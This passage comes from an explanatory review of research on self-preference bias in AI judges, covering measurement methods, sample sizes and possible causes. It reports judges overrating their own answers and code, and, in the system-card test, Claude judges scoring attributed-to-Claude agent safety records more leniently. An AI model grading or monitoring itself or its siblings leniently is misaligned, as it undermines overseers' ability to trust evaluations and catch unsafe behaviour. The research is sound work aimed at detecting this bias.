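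Matching is even harder on open-ended tasks. The substitutes for GPT-4's news summaries came from models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. A substitute that lost to the reference summary may still have been much better than GPT-4's losing summary. GPT-4's excess of −22.8 points may therefore reflect the substitutes' higher quality, so it isn't good evidence that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries.

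Roytburg and colleagues offer a second argument for the role of uncertainty. They measured the entropy of each vote, which is 1 when the judge is split evenly between the answers and 0 when it is certain. On questions the judge had got wrong, its entropy was about the same whether it was judging its own answer or a substitute (again a correlation of 0.85), so it was no more confident when judging its own answer. But entropy doesn't show which answer the judge favors. An extremely biased judge that votes for its own wrong answer with probability 0.9 and for a substitute with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 in both cases.

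### How many items an audit needs

Several rows of the main table have too few items to show that a bias is absent. For example, Qwen2.5-14B's excess of −2.8 points on mathematics comes from 28 items, and the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to +8 points. A judge with a real excess of 6 points could easily produce this result.

Anyone planning to audit a judge can work out beforehand how many items to collect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power), the number is approximately

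N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / δ)²

where δ is the smallest excess worth detecting and s is again the standard deviation of the paired differences. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power.

Roytburg and colleagues' results give a rough value for s. Gemma-2-27B had an excess of 1.4 points on 99 mathematics items, with a p-value of 0.32. This implies a standard error of about 3 points, and multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 30. Several other rows imply similar values. With s = 30 and δ = 6, the formula gives (2.8 × 5)² = 196 items.

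| Smallest excess to detect (points) | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18 |
| 12 | 49 |
| 10 | 71 |
| 6 | 196 |
| 3 | 784 |

So a row with 50 items can reliably detect an excess of about 12 points and a row with 20 items one of about 19. This is why Qwen2.5-72B's 20 points on mathematics could reach significance with only 20 items while many smaller effects would have gone unnoticed. (The formula is slightly optimistic for samples this small.)

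All 196 items must be ones where the judge's answer lost and some substitute lost too. Finding them takes at least 980 questions if the judge loses a fifth of its comparisons, and at least 3,920 if it loses one in twenty. Strong judges therefore need the most questions to audit, because they lose least often.

The items should also be different questions. Qwen2.5-0.5B's row lists 1,476 items against a single opponent, but the experiment it reproduces used 500 requests, so the same requests must appear several times. Repeated votes on one request tend to agree, so a test that treats them as independent will make the result look more certain than it is.

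A one-sided test could detect the same 6-point excess with only about 155 items, but it would miss a judge that marks its own work down. The next experiment suggests that such judges are fairly common.

### Equal answers instead of losing ones

Yang and colleagues avoid the hard questions by using pairs of nearly equal answers, so the judge's own answer needn't be a failure. As before, they measure how often a judge picks its own answer in both orders, then subtract a baseline from pairs of answers by two other models. For the baseline, they designate one answer in each pair as the target and count how often the judge picks the target in both orders.

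The table shows seven of the 20 models, from the one that favoured itself most to the one that favoured itself least. The last column comes from a separate test, in which each judge had to pick the better answer in each of 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points out of 10.

| Judge | Own-pick rate (%) | Baseline (%) | Bias (points) | Correct on clear-cut pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
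| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | +30.7 | 87 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8 | 41.6 | +15.2 | 81 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.0 | 41.5 | +9.5 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5 | 37.1 | +2.4 | 82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 51 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.7 | 10.8 | −10.2 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 | 84 |

Llama-3.2-3B's score of zero reflects its inconsistency, since it picked its own answer in both orders in only about seven of 1,004 pairs. A judge that nearly always picks the first answer, for example, will score close to zero regardless of which answer it would prefer based on content. DeepSeek-V3-0324 also scored close to zero, but it was consistent much more often and picked the better answer in 82% of the clear-cut pairs, so its score is some evidence that it has little self-preference.

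The clear-cut test also changes the overall count, because Yang and colleagues take a judge's bias seriously only if it scores at least 80%, and only 13 of the 20 models do. Of those 13, six favour themselves by more than 8 points, four favour other models by more than 8 points, and three lie in between. Kimi-K2-Thinking is one of the nine models that favoured others' answers, but it did no better than chance on the clear-cut test. Neither did GLM-4.5-Air, even though its baseline implies that it gave consistent verdicts on most near-equal pairs. A judge that responds so consistently to the content should recognise a clearly better answer, so one of its two results may be faulty.

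The baseline does less than Yang and colleagues claim for it. They say that subtracting it removes the effect of general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. But in a pair of answers by two other models, the choice of target is arbitrary. If the judge gives a consistent verdict on a share c of such pairs, the target will win about half of them:

baseline ≈ c / 2

The baseline therefore can't exceed 50%, and it measures only how consistent the judge is. LongCat's 43.4% means it gave consistent verdicts on about 87% of the pairs. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would have an own-pick rate of 100% and a baseline of 50%. Its measured bias would be +50 points, even though authorship doesn't affect its verdicts. Much of LongCat's +30.7 could in principle come from the same effect.

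The result is more robust in other respects. All 1,311 of LongCat's pairs come from the same 100 requests, so Yang and colleagues resampled whole requests to calculate its confidence interval, which runs from 25.9 to 35.0 points. They also varied the margin within which two answers count as equal. When only answers with identical scores counted, LongCat's bias was +33.6 points, and with a margin of 0.75 it was +26.6. Claude's stayed between −19.6 and −22.8. The exact margin evidently matters little. But the same two outside models supplied the scores every time, so if both underrate something LongCat does well, a stricter margin won't correct that error.

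The two methods measure different things. When a problem has a known solution, Roytburg and colleagues can identify a wrong vote and estimate how much the judge's authorship, or something correlated with it, contributed to the error. Their method doesn't cover pairs in which both answers are correct, and it yields too little data on strong judges. Yang and colleagues get over a thousand pairs per judge from 100 requests, in open-ended writing where style counts. But when two answers are equally good, picking either one isn't a mistake. Their measure describes how a judge breaks near-ties, which matters most when ranking closely matched models and is little evidence of whether the judge would catch its own errors.

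### Keeping the answers and changing the judge

Neither method shows whether a judge prefers its own answers because they are its own or because they have some quality that every judge prefers. If other judges also picked LongCat's answers 74% of the time, LongCat's own votes would not suggest bias. Having different judges compare the same answers would distinguish the two explanations.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with 620 questions from practising American doctors. Eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, answered every question, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For every answer, the measure is

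rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

A positive number means that the model that wrote the answer ranked it closer to first than the other judges did. Quality cancels out because all the judges rank the same text, and leniency has no effect because a ranking has only one first place. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. The experimenters had calculated that about 119 paired observations would detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations with 90% power (a 9-point excess if the standard deviation is 30), so 620 questions were more than enough.

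This result is much more uniform than Yang and colleagues' finding that about half the models tended to disfavour their own answers. The two Claude models in the medical experiment favoured their own answers, unlike Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models, the task and the measure all differ, so it isn't clear which accounts for the difference in results.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge favours answers from its own model or model family more than human annotators do, and by a wider margin than control judges from other families. They used 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, each with human votes. Nine of the twelve combinations of a judge with a related writer showed this preference, most clearly in votes on overall quality and on how natural the text sounded. Many of the answers came from older models in the judge's family, so this is mostly evidence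 about families, not about a model's own text.

Changing the judge doesn't rule out the possibility that a model favors its own answers because they meet its standards. A model that gives more weight to citing sources than other models do will probably cite more of them, and will also reward answers that cite them. It will then rank its own answers higher than other judges do, but it might rate another model's well-sourced answer just as highly. To rule this out, researchers need either a substitute answer in the judge's own style or a task in which style plays no part. Chae and colleagues used such a task in their experiment with story ingredients, where the judges had no prose to grade. Self-preference disappeared when the source of each selection was hidden. After they allowed for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, a small bias against the judges' own selections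 remained. Selecting ingredients is a far narrower task than answering a doctor's question, but the result is consistent with judges responding mainly to the way their own answers are written.

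## Scoring with rubrics and ranking several answers

If a judge favours its own answers mainly for their style, precise criteria ought to help. A judge that picks the better of two summaries can reward a style it likes, but one that checks whether a summary gives the cost of the bridge repairs has little room for taste. (Yang and colleagues apply a similar idea to pairwise comparison, with a separate vote on each dimension of quality.)

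In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models from five families both write and grade answers. In the main version of their test, the judge sees a conversation with one criterion at a time and replies "true" or "false" to whether the last answer meets it. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet them all.

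### Criteria that a program can check

For two of the three collections in the study, a program can check every criterion, so the reference labels don't depend on anyone's judgment. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems with hidden tests, and the experimenters turned each test into a criterion, giving 5,685 criteria for 177 problems. The judge has to work out whether a solution passes each test.

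They then looked only at the criteria that an answer had failed:

false-pass rate = failed criteria that the judge marks as met / all failed criteria

ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own answers / average false-pass rate on answers from other families

The second rate serves as the control, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Here are seven of the twelve judges on LiveCodeBench:

| Judge | False passes, own code (%) | False passes, other families' code (%) | Ratio | Difference (points) |
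|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 20.2 | +36.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8 | 13.0 | 2.2 | +15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7 | 16.6 | 1.8 | +13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8 | 57.9 | 1.3 | +19.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.3 | 50.9 | 1.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0.8 | −1.3 |

Eight of the twelve ratios are clearly above 1, so exact criteria don't remove the bias. GPT-5 has the highest ratio even though it was the most accurate judge of the twelve, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

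The ratio can make differences between judges look larger or smaller than they are. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures. Llama 4 Maverick has a modest ratio but the second-largest difference in points. A very lenient judge can't have a high ratio. On IFEval, Gemma-3-4B passed 95.8% of other families' failures, so its ratio could not exceed 1.04 (it was 1.03). Only two of the twelve ratios on IFEval are clearly above 1, but the strongest models failed too few criteria there for a good test. GPT-5, for example, failed 32 and wrongly passed itself on 7 of them.

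To account for strong models making subtler mistakes, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often the twelve judges graded them correctly. In their main comparison, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest group. They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was still 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B.

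The evidence is weaker for GPT-oss-120B. Its ratios in the two hardest of the four groups were 1.1 and 2.0, neither distinguishable from 1. The published ratios also imply that it wrongly passed about 30% of GPT-5's failed tests, compared with 20% of its own. It may favour another OpenAI model, or GPT-5's mistakes may just be hard to detect.

If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes the code, it will probably misread it again when it grades. None of these checks rules this out, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. Roytburg and colleagues address this by checking against substitutes that give the same wrong answer, but the rubric study has no equivalent. So the 38% is good evidence that GPT-5 checks its own code poorly, but weaker evidence that it favours the code because it wrote it.

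The published margin of error for GPT-5's ratio (16.6 to 24.6) is also too narrow, because the calculation treats every test as independent. A problem has 32 tests on average, so GPT-5's 337 failed tests equal the number of tests in about eleven problems.

Pombal and colleagues also had the nine models with public weights grade the IFEval answers by pairwise comparison and by giving one overall mark. Rubric grading produced much less self-preference than pairwise comparison, and about as much as the overall mark. The judges saw the same criteria in every version, so precise criteria can't explain why rubrics did better than pairwise comparison. The likelier reason is that a rubric judge doesn't see its own answer next to another model's.

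### Criteria that need judgement

The third collection, HealthBench, contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 human-written criteria. Some criteria are negative, so an answer loses points for meeting them ("is overly verbose", for example). No program can check the criteria, so the reference label was the majority vote of five large models, one from each family.

The results were much more mixed than on code. Six judges had ratios clearly above 1, four had ratios clearly below it, and two had ratios not clearly different from 1. GPT-5 was wrongly favourable on 8.3% of the criteria that its own answers failed, compared with 5.4% for other families' answers. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate was lower for its own answers (17.0%) than for other families' answers (24.1%). The reference probably hides some of the bias, because every family votes on it, including the judge's own. When the experimenters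 left the judge's own family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

To see how far this moves a benchmark, they compared each model's total score from a given judge with its score from the panel:

shift = (judge's score − panel's score) − the judge's average difference over all twelve models

The last term removes the judge's general leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma-3-4B raised its own score by 10.9 points and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. Pombal and colleagues see a clear pattern of judges overrating themselves, but five of the twelve shifts are negative. Self-preference also doesn't account for all of Gemma-3-4B's 10.9 points, since six other judges overrated that model by 3 to 5 points. GPT-5's shift would not have changed the ranking here, because the panel already put GPT-5 eight points ahead of the next model, but a shift of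 that size could easily change the ranking when scores are closer.

The researchers then estimated which kinds of criterion make the bias worse. They calculated how much each property of a criterion multiplies the odds of a wrongly favourable verdict when the judge grades its own answer, beyond any effect the property has on verdicts about other models' answers.

| Property of the criterion | Odds multiplied by |
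|---|---|
| Theme: communication | 6.5 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.2 |
| Theme: global health | 2.1 |
| Theme: complex responses | 1.5 |
| Negative criterion | 1.08 |

The figure for communication is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 38. Pombal and colleagues conclude that subjective topics are especially vulnerable. However, HealthBench also labels each criterion by the aspect of quality it checks, and criteria about the quality of communication produced no more self-preference than criteria about accuracy (a factor of 0.97). The theme of a criterion may therefore matter for some reason other than subjectivity.

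### Ranking eight medical answers

The medical experiment of Ansari and colleagues used two models from each of four developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.8-27B. Each judge scored every answer to a question from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, then ranked the answers. The ranking did not have to follow the scores.

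Suppose five outside judges rank an answer 2nd, 3rd, 3rd, 4th and 4th, an average of 3.2, and the model that wrote it ranks it 2nd. The rank bias is 3.2 − 2 = 1.2 places.

The table below shows the real averages. The first two columns of numbers are derived from the published win rates and biases. Score bias is the judge's average mark for its own answers minus the other judges' average mark for the same answers.

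| Judge | Outside judges' rank for its answers | Its own rank for them | Rank bias | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
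| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Marks alone can be misleading about self-preference, because a judge that marks all answers harshly can give its own answers low marks and still rank them above others. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of their competitors.

Rank bias is limited because no answer can rank higher than first. The outside judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its rank bias could hardly exceed 1.0. Its measured bias was 0.97, close to that limit. Opus may favour itself as strongly as GPT-5.6 Sol does, but this measure couldn't detect a bias that strong in Opus.

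The overall average of 1.22 places is also slightly inflated. When a judge moves its own answer up by x places, the other seven answers together fall by x. The outside judges also move their own answers up, which pushes each answer they compete with down by an average of x/7. The measured bias is therefore x + x/7, so 1.22 corresponds to a real lift of about 1.07 places.

The criteria made little difference. On a sample of 100 questions, the judges ranked the answers again without any criteria, and the average bias was 1.26 places. This is a weak test of rubrics, though, because the ranking never had to follow the marks.

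Longer answers did better on every kind of measure, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. But length doesn't explain the bias in any simple way, since the models favoured their own answers less when those answers were longer than usual for them.

In a second experiment, the same eight models played the doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, about half as large as for single answers, with no clear trend from two turns to eight. Here the models favoured themselves more when a conversation was longer than usual. Qwen3.5-122B had the best average rank of the eight models after two turns and the worst after eight turns, but at every length it ranked its own conversations higher than the other judges did.

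All of these comparisons are between models. The physicians had not finished their review when Ansari and colleagues published, so GPT-5.6 Sol could be right about some of its answers and the other seven judges wrong.

### Favour within a model family

Ansari and colleagues also report that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They note that this average includes each model's verdict on itself, so it can't show whether a model also favours its sibling. But if the average weights both judges equally, combining it with the main result gives an estimate. Let s be the number of places by which a model lifts its own answer relative to other families' judges, and f the number by which its sibling lifts the same answer. The sibling is one of the seven outside judges in the main measure, so

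(s + f) / 2 = 1.27 and s − f/7 = 1.22

which gives s ≈ 1.4 and f ≈ 1.2. On these figures, a sibling favours an answer nearly as much as the model that wrote it, and most of the apparent self-preference is favour for the family.

A study of image captions also found that models favour captions from related models. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve models that accept both images and text write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without, producing about 1.3 million scores in all.

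They averaged the scores for every combination of judge and writer. Then they rescaled each judge's averages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes differences in leniency. Finally, they rescaled each writer's adjusted scores across the twelve judges in the same way, which removes differences in caption quality. A model's final score for its own captions is the number of standard deviations between its adjusted score for them and the average across judges.

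All twelve models had positive scores for their own captions, both with and without reference captions. With reference captions, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption about a beekeeper and beehives, although the picture showed neither.

These scores measure how unusual a judge's ratings are, but not how many points the judge adds. If eleven judges agree exactly about a model's captions and the model itself rates them higher, its score is the maximum, 3.3, whether it adds one point or fifty. An extreme rating from another judge can also hide self-preference. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions so low that it widened the spread of ratings for them, and removing LLaVA-1.5 raises Qwen's own score from 0.49 to 0.93.

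Among the four models built on Qwen language models, nine of the twelve scores for one another's captions were positive. Across all 495 possible groups of four from the twelve models, only one higher level of mutual favour occurred. When LLaVA-1.5 had no reference captions, it favoured two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, by 1.40 and 1.30, slightly more than the 1.26 for its own captions. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's components and training data, and LLaVA-OneVision learned partly from captions by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, also favoured each other strongly. Koyama and colleagues can't say why, because the developers haven't disclosed enough about the training data.

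A reference text might seem an obvious way to keep a judge honest. Its effect was inconsistent:

| Judge | Self-preference score without reference captions | With reference captions |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.86 | 2.62 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 |

The increases don't necessarily mean that the reference captions made those judges favour themselves more. If the captions brought the other judges closer together, the same small departure from them would produce a higher score. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with automatic metrics, a human-written reference weakened the bias, so the effect of a reference may depend on the kind of judge.

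### Telling the judge who wrote the text

The experiments so far in this section test whether a judge favours certain text without knowing who wrote it. Ansari and colleagues also ran a test on 200 questions with the writer's name on every answer. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so hiding the names does little to prevent the bias.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model and its testing, reports a test of the effect of the name alone. Anthropic often uses Claude models to review the behaviour of other Claude models, and wanted to know whether they judge them more leniently. The judge read artificial records of an AI agent at work and scored how safely the agent had behaved on a ten-point scale. Some records included unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. A smaller Claude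 model, different from all the judges, had produced every record, but the prompt attributed each one either to Claude or to another developer's model.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more lenient scores to records attributed to Claude, especially if the prompt stated that the grader was also Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured these records in three of the four versions of the test. Scores differed by less than 0.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and by less than 0.1 for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, where the difference was not statistically significant.

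Only the name changes, so quality and style can't affect the result. For the same reason, a judge could pass this test and still favour its own writing when the author isn't named, as all eight models in the medical experiment did.

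## Why a model may favour its own text

When a model grades text without being told who wrote it, any preference for its own writing must come from something in the text. The model might recognise the text as its own, or it might give higher scores to familiar wording. It might also approve its own wrong answer because it would make the same mistake again. There is some evidence for each explanation, and more than one could apply to the same model. They need different remedies, because rewording a text can hide who wrote it but won't correct a mistake that the model would repeat. Telling a model that it wrote a text can also change its scores, whether or not the claim is true.

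### Self-recognition

Panickssery and colleagues asked whether models prefer their own summaries *because* they recognise them. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a human. In one test it had to pick the summary it had written, and in the other the one it preferred. The score is the probability the model assigned to its own summary, averaged over both orders, so 0.5 means it couldn't tell the two apart in the first test or had no preference in the second.

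On XSUM, GPT-4 scored 0.67 for self-recognition and 0.71 for self-preference, while Llama 2 scored 0.51 for both. Three models are too few to establish a trend, so the researchers altered the models' ability to recognise their own text. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, labelled to show which summary the model had written, and tested them on another 500. As a control, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels.

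| Training given to GPT-3.5 | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN: recognition | CNN: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognise own summary (XSUM articles) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recognise own summary (CNN articles) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the longer summary (CNN articles) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the one with more vowels (CNN articles) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

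A model's preference for its own text rises and falls almost exactly with its ability to recognise that text. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that recognition causes preference. Copies of the model trained on unrelated tasks follow the same linear relationship, which the researchers take to show that the training procedure didn't create the correlation.

But those copies are also the best reason to doubt the conclusion. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary, a task unrelated to authorship, cut its recognition score on CNN from 0.48 to 0.17, and its preference score fell to 0.19. The simplest explanation is that the trained model picks the longer summary whatever the question is, and that GPT-3.5's own summaries were presumably the shorter ones. Similarly, a model trained to pick its own summary may keep picking it when asked for the better one, because the two prompts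 are much alike and both require the answer "1" or "2". The same learned response could therefore produce both scores. In that case, their correlation wouldn't explain why a model without this training prefers its own text.

The Llama 2 results are also hard to reconcile with one another. After training on XSUM, Llama 2 had a lower average recognition score on that dataset (0.45, down from 0.51), but it correctly picked its own summary in both orders for 65% of pairs, up from 9%.

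Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that self-recognition causes self-preference. They point out that if a model recognises its text by its length, then length is part of how recognition works rather than a rival explanation. This point is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any trait that distinguishes a model's text could count as a means of recognition.

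Models tested without additional training provide more direct evidence. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, the rank correlation between the model's confidence that it wrote a summary and its preference for that summary was 0.41. However, the preference could be causing the confidence, with the model identifying whichever summary it prefers as its own.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found signs that a model asked to identify its own answer may simply pick the one it thinks is best. They asked ten models to write questions whose answers would help them recognise themselves. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the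 time. Weaker models tended to pick stronger models' answers as their own, and the pattern was much the same when the experimenters asked the models which answer they preferred.

Newer models did no better in *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, read texts written by all ten and tried to pick each text's author from a list. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, and random guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. When asked whether it had written a text, GPT-5 almost always answered no. Yet it had the highest self-preference ratio in Pombal and colleagues' test on code, so a judge apparently doesn't need to recognise its own work to grade it leniently.

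A model may still be able to recognise its own text when it doesn't claim it. GPT-4 rarely claimed a summary that it saw alone, but it could often pick its own from a pair. Sometimes the cue is superficial, such as length. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), the model largely lost its ability to tell its own text from other models' text once the experimenters equalised the lengths, but it could still distinguish its own text from human writing.

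A sharper test would use the judge's mistakes about authorship. If recognition drives the preference, a judge should favour another model's text when it mistakes that text for its own, and should not favour its own text when it fails to recognise it. The texts would have to be equally good by an outside standard, and even then the judge might identify a text as its own because it preferred it, rather than the reverse.

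### Familiarity

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it if it likes text that it finds predictable. Perplexity measures this. For a text of T tokens, where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to token t after reading everything before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

Suppose a model has read "The council voted to" and gives the next three tokens, "close the bridge", probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If it gives "shutter the span" probabilities of 1/16, 1/4 and 1/64, the perplexity is 16. The two phrases mean the same thing, but the first is closer to what this model would have written.

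*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested eight judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people voted between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest of the eight, but it probably overstates the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. The other 12% probably include many near-ties and careless votes, on which even an unbiased judge would often disagree with the voters.

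The experimenters then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, and compared the judge's votes with the human votes in each group. Four judges (two versions of Vicuna, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12B) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Two weaker models, Dolly and StableLM, didn't fit the pattern. At the same difference in perplexity, the first four judges favoured their own answers about as much as other models' answers.

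If familiarity fully explains self-preference, a judge rewards any text, whoever wrote it, that resembles what the judge would have written, and its own text usually comes closest. The preference should then disappear when another model's text is equally good and equally predictable to the judge.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it excludes GPT-4, the most biased judge, whose perplexities the experimenters couldn't obtain. They later tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured predictable text more than people did. But the collection contained none of these models' answers, so the result can't show how much of their self-preference comes from familiarity. Predictable answers may also differ from less predictable ones in other ways. For example, longer texts tend to have lower perplexity because the model has more context for predicting each token, and some judges favour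 long answers more than people do.

*Who Judges Matters*, a newer study, had judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compare answers in 9,312 trials, with no judge grading its own text. Each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other three judges. Judges also assigned much higher probability to text from their own family, with an average log-probability per token of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for text from other families (perplexities of about 2 and 4).

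The researchers estimated the effect of model family on the votes while allowing for quality, style and length. When they also allowed for how predictable the judge found each answer, the estimate fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. They don't conclude that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. A judge may find an answer predictable because it meets the judge's standards, and reward it for that reason. The researchers say a direct test would vary a text's predictability while keeping its quality fixed.

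Chae and colleagues use their story-ingredient experiment to argue against familiarity as the explanation. The models' choices of ingredients differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had chosen a set 50.7% of the time. A judge's own sets should therefore have been the most familiar to it, yet judges that weren't told the source showed no general self-preference. But the ingredients were ready-made sentences in shuffled order, and there is little reason to expect a model to predict such a list more easily just because it chose the items. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a preference for familiar choices than against a preference for familiar wording.

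### Shared mistakes

A judge often has to solve the problem itself to decide whether an answer is right. If the same model wrote the answer, whatever misled it the first time will probably mislead it again. A reader made this argument in a comment on the forum post in which Panickssery and colleagues summarised their paper, and added that the same would happen if one person worked through the problem twice.

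Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. Each time model A tries it, the model answers 14 with probability 0.7, 12 with probability 0.2 and 16 with probability 0.1. As judge, A solves the problem again and accepts an answer only if it matches the new one. A's own wrong answers are 14 seven times out of eight and 16 the rest of the time, so the probability that A accepts one is

7/8 × 0.7 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.625

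Model B is wrong just as often, but it answers 16 with probability 0.6 and 14 with probability 0.2. The probability that A accepts one of B's wrong answers is

1/4 × 0.7 + 3/4 × 0.1 = 0.25

Model A accepts its own mistakes two and a half times as often as model B's, even though its verdicts don't depend on who wrote an answer or how it is worded. A accepts an answer of 14 from B as readily as it accepts the same answer from itself.

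There is evidence that judges rely on their own beliefs even when they have a reference answer to grade against. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by sometimes swapping the reference for a different answer. The judges tended to disregard the new reference if it contradicted their beliefs. When it matched their beliefs, they graded almost as accurately as with the original.

The same mechanism could also lead a model to favour text from a sibling model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when they shared a developer or a base architecture. Agreement was also higher between accurate models, so two strong models from rival developers may overlook the same errors.

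A whole panel of judges can share the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, such a panel provides about as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent judges. When the panel supplies the reference label, a model that makes the same error as the panel may look unbiased because the label is wrong too.

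Shared mistakes don't explain all of the bias. When Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, three judges still favoured their own version. Shared mistakes also explain little about a judge's preference between two equally good replies to an open-ended request, where neither contains a mistake. An experimenter could separate shared mistakes from familiarity by keeping the judge's wrong answer and changing the wording around it, then keeping the wording and changing the answer. If shared mistakes cause the bias, only the second change should remove it.

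### Stated authorship

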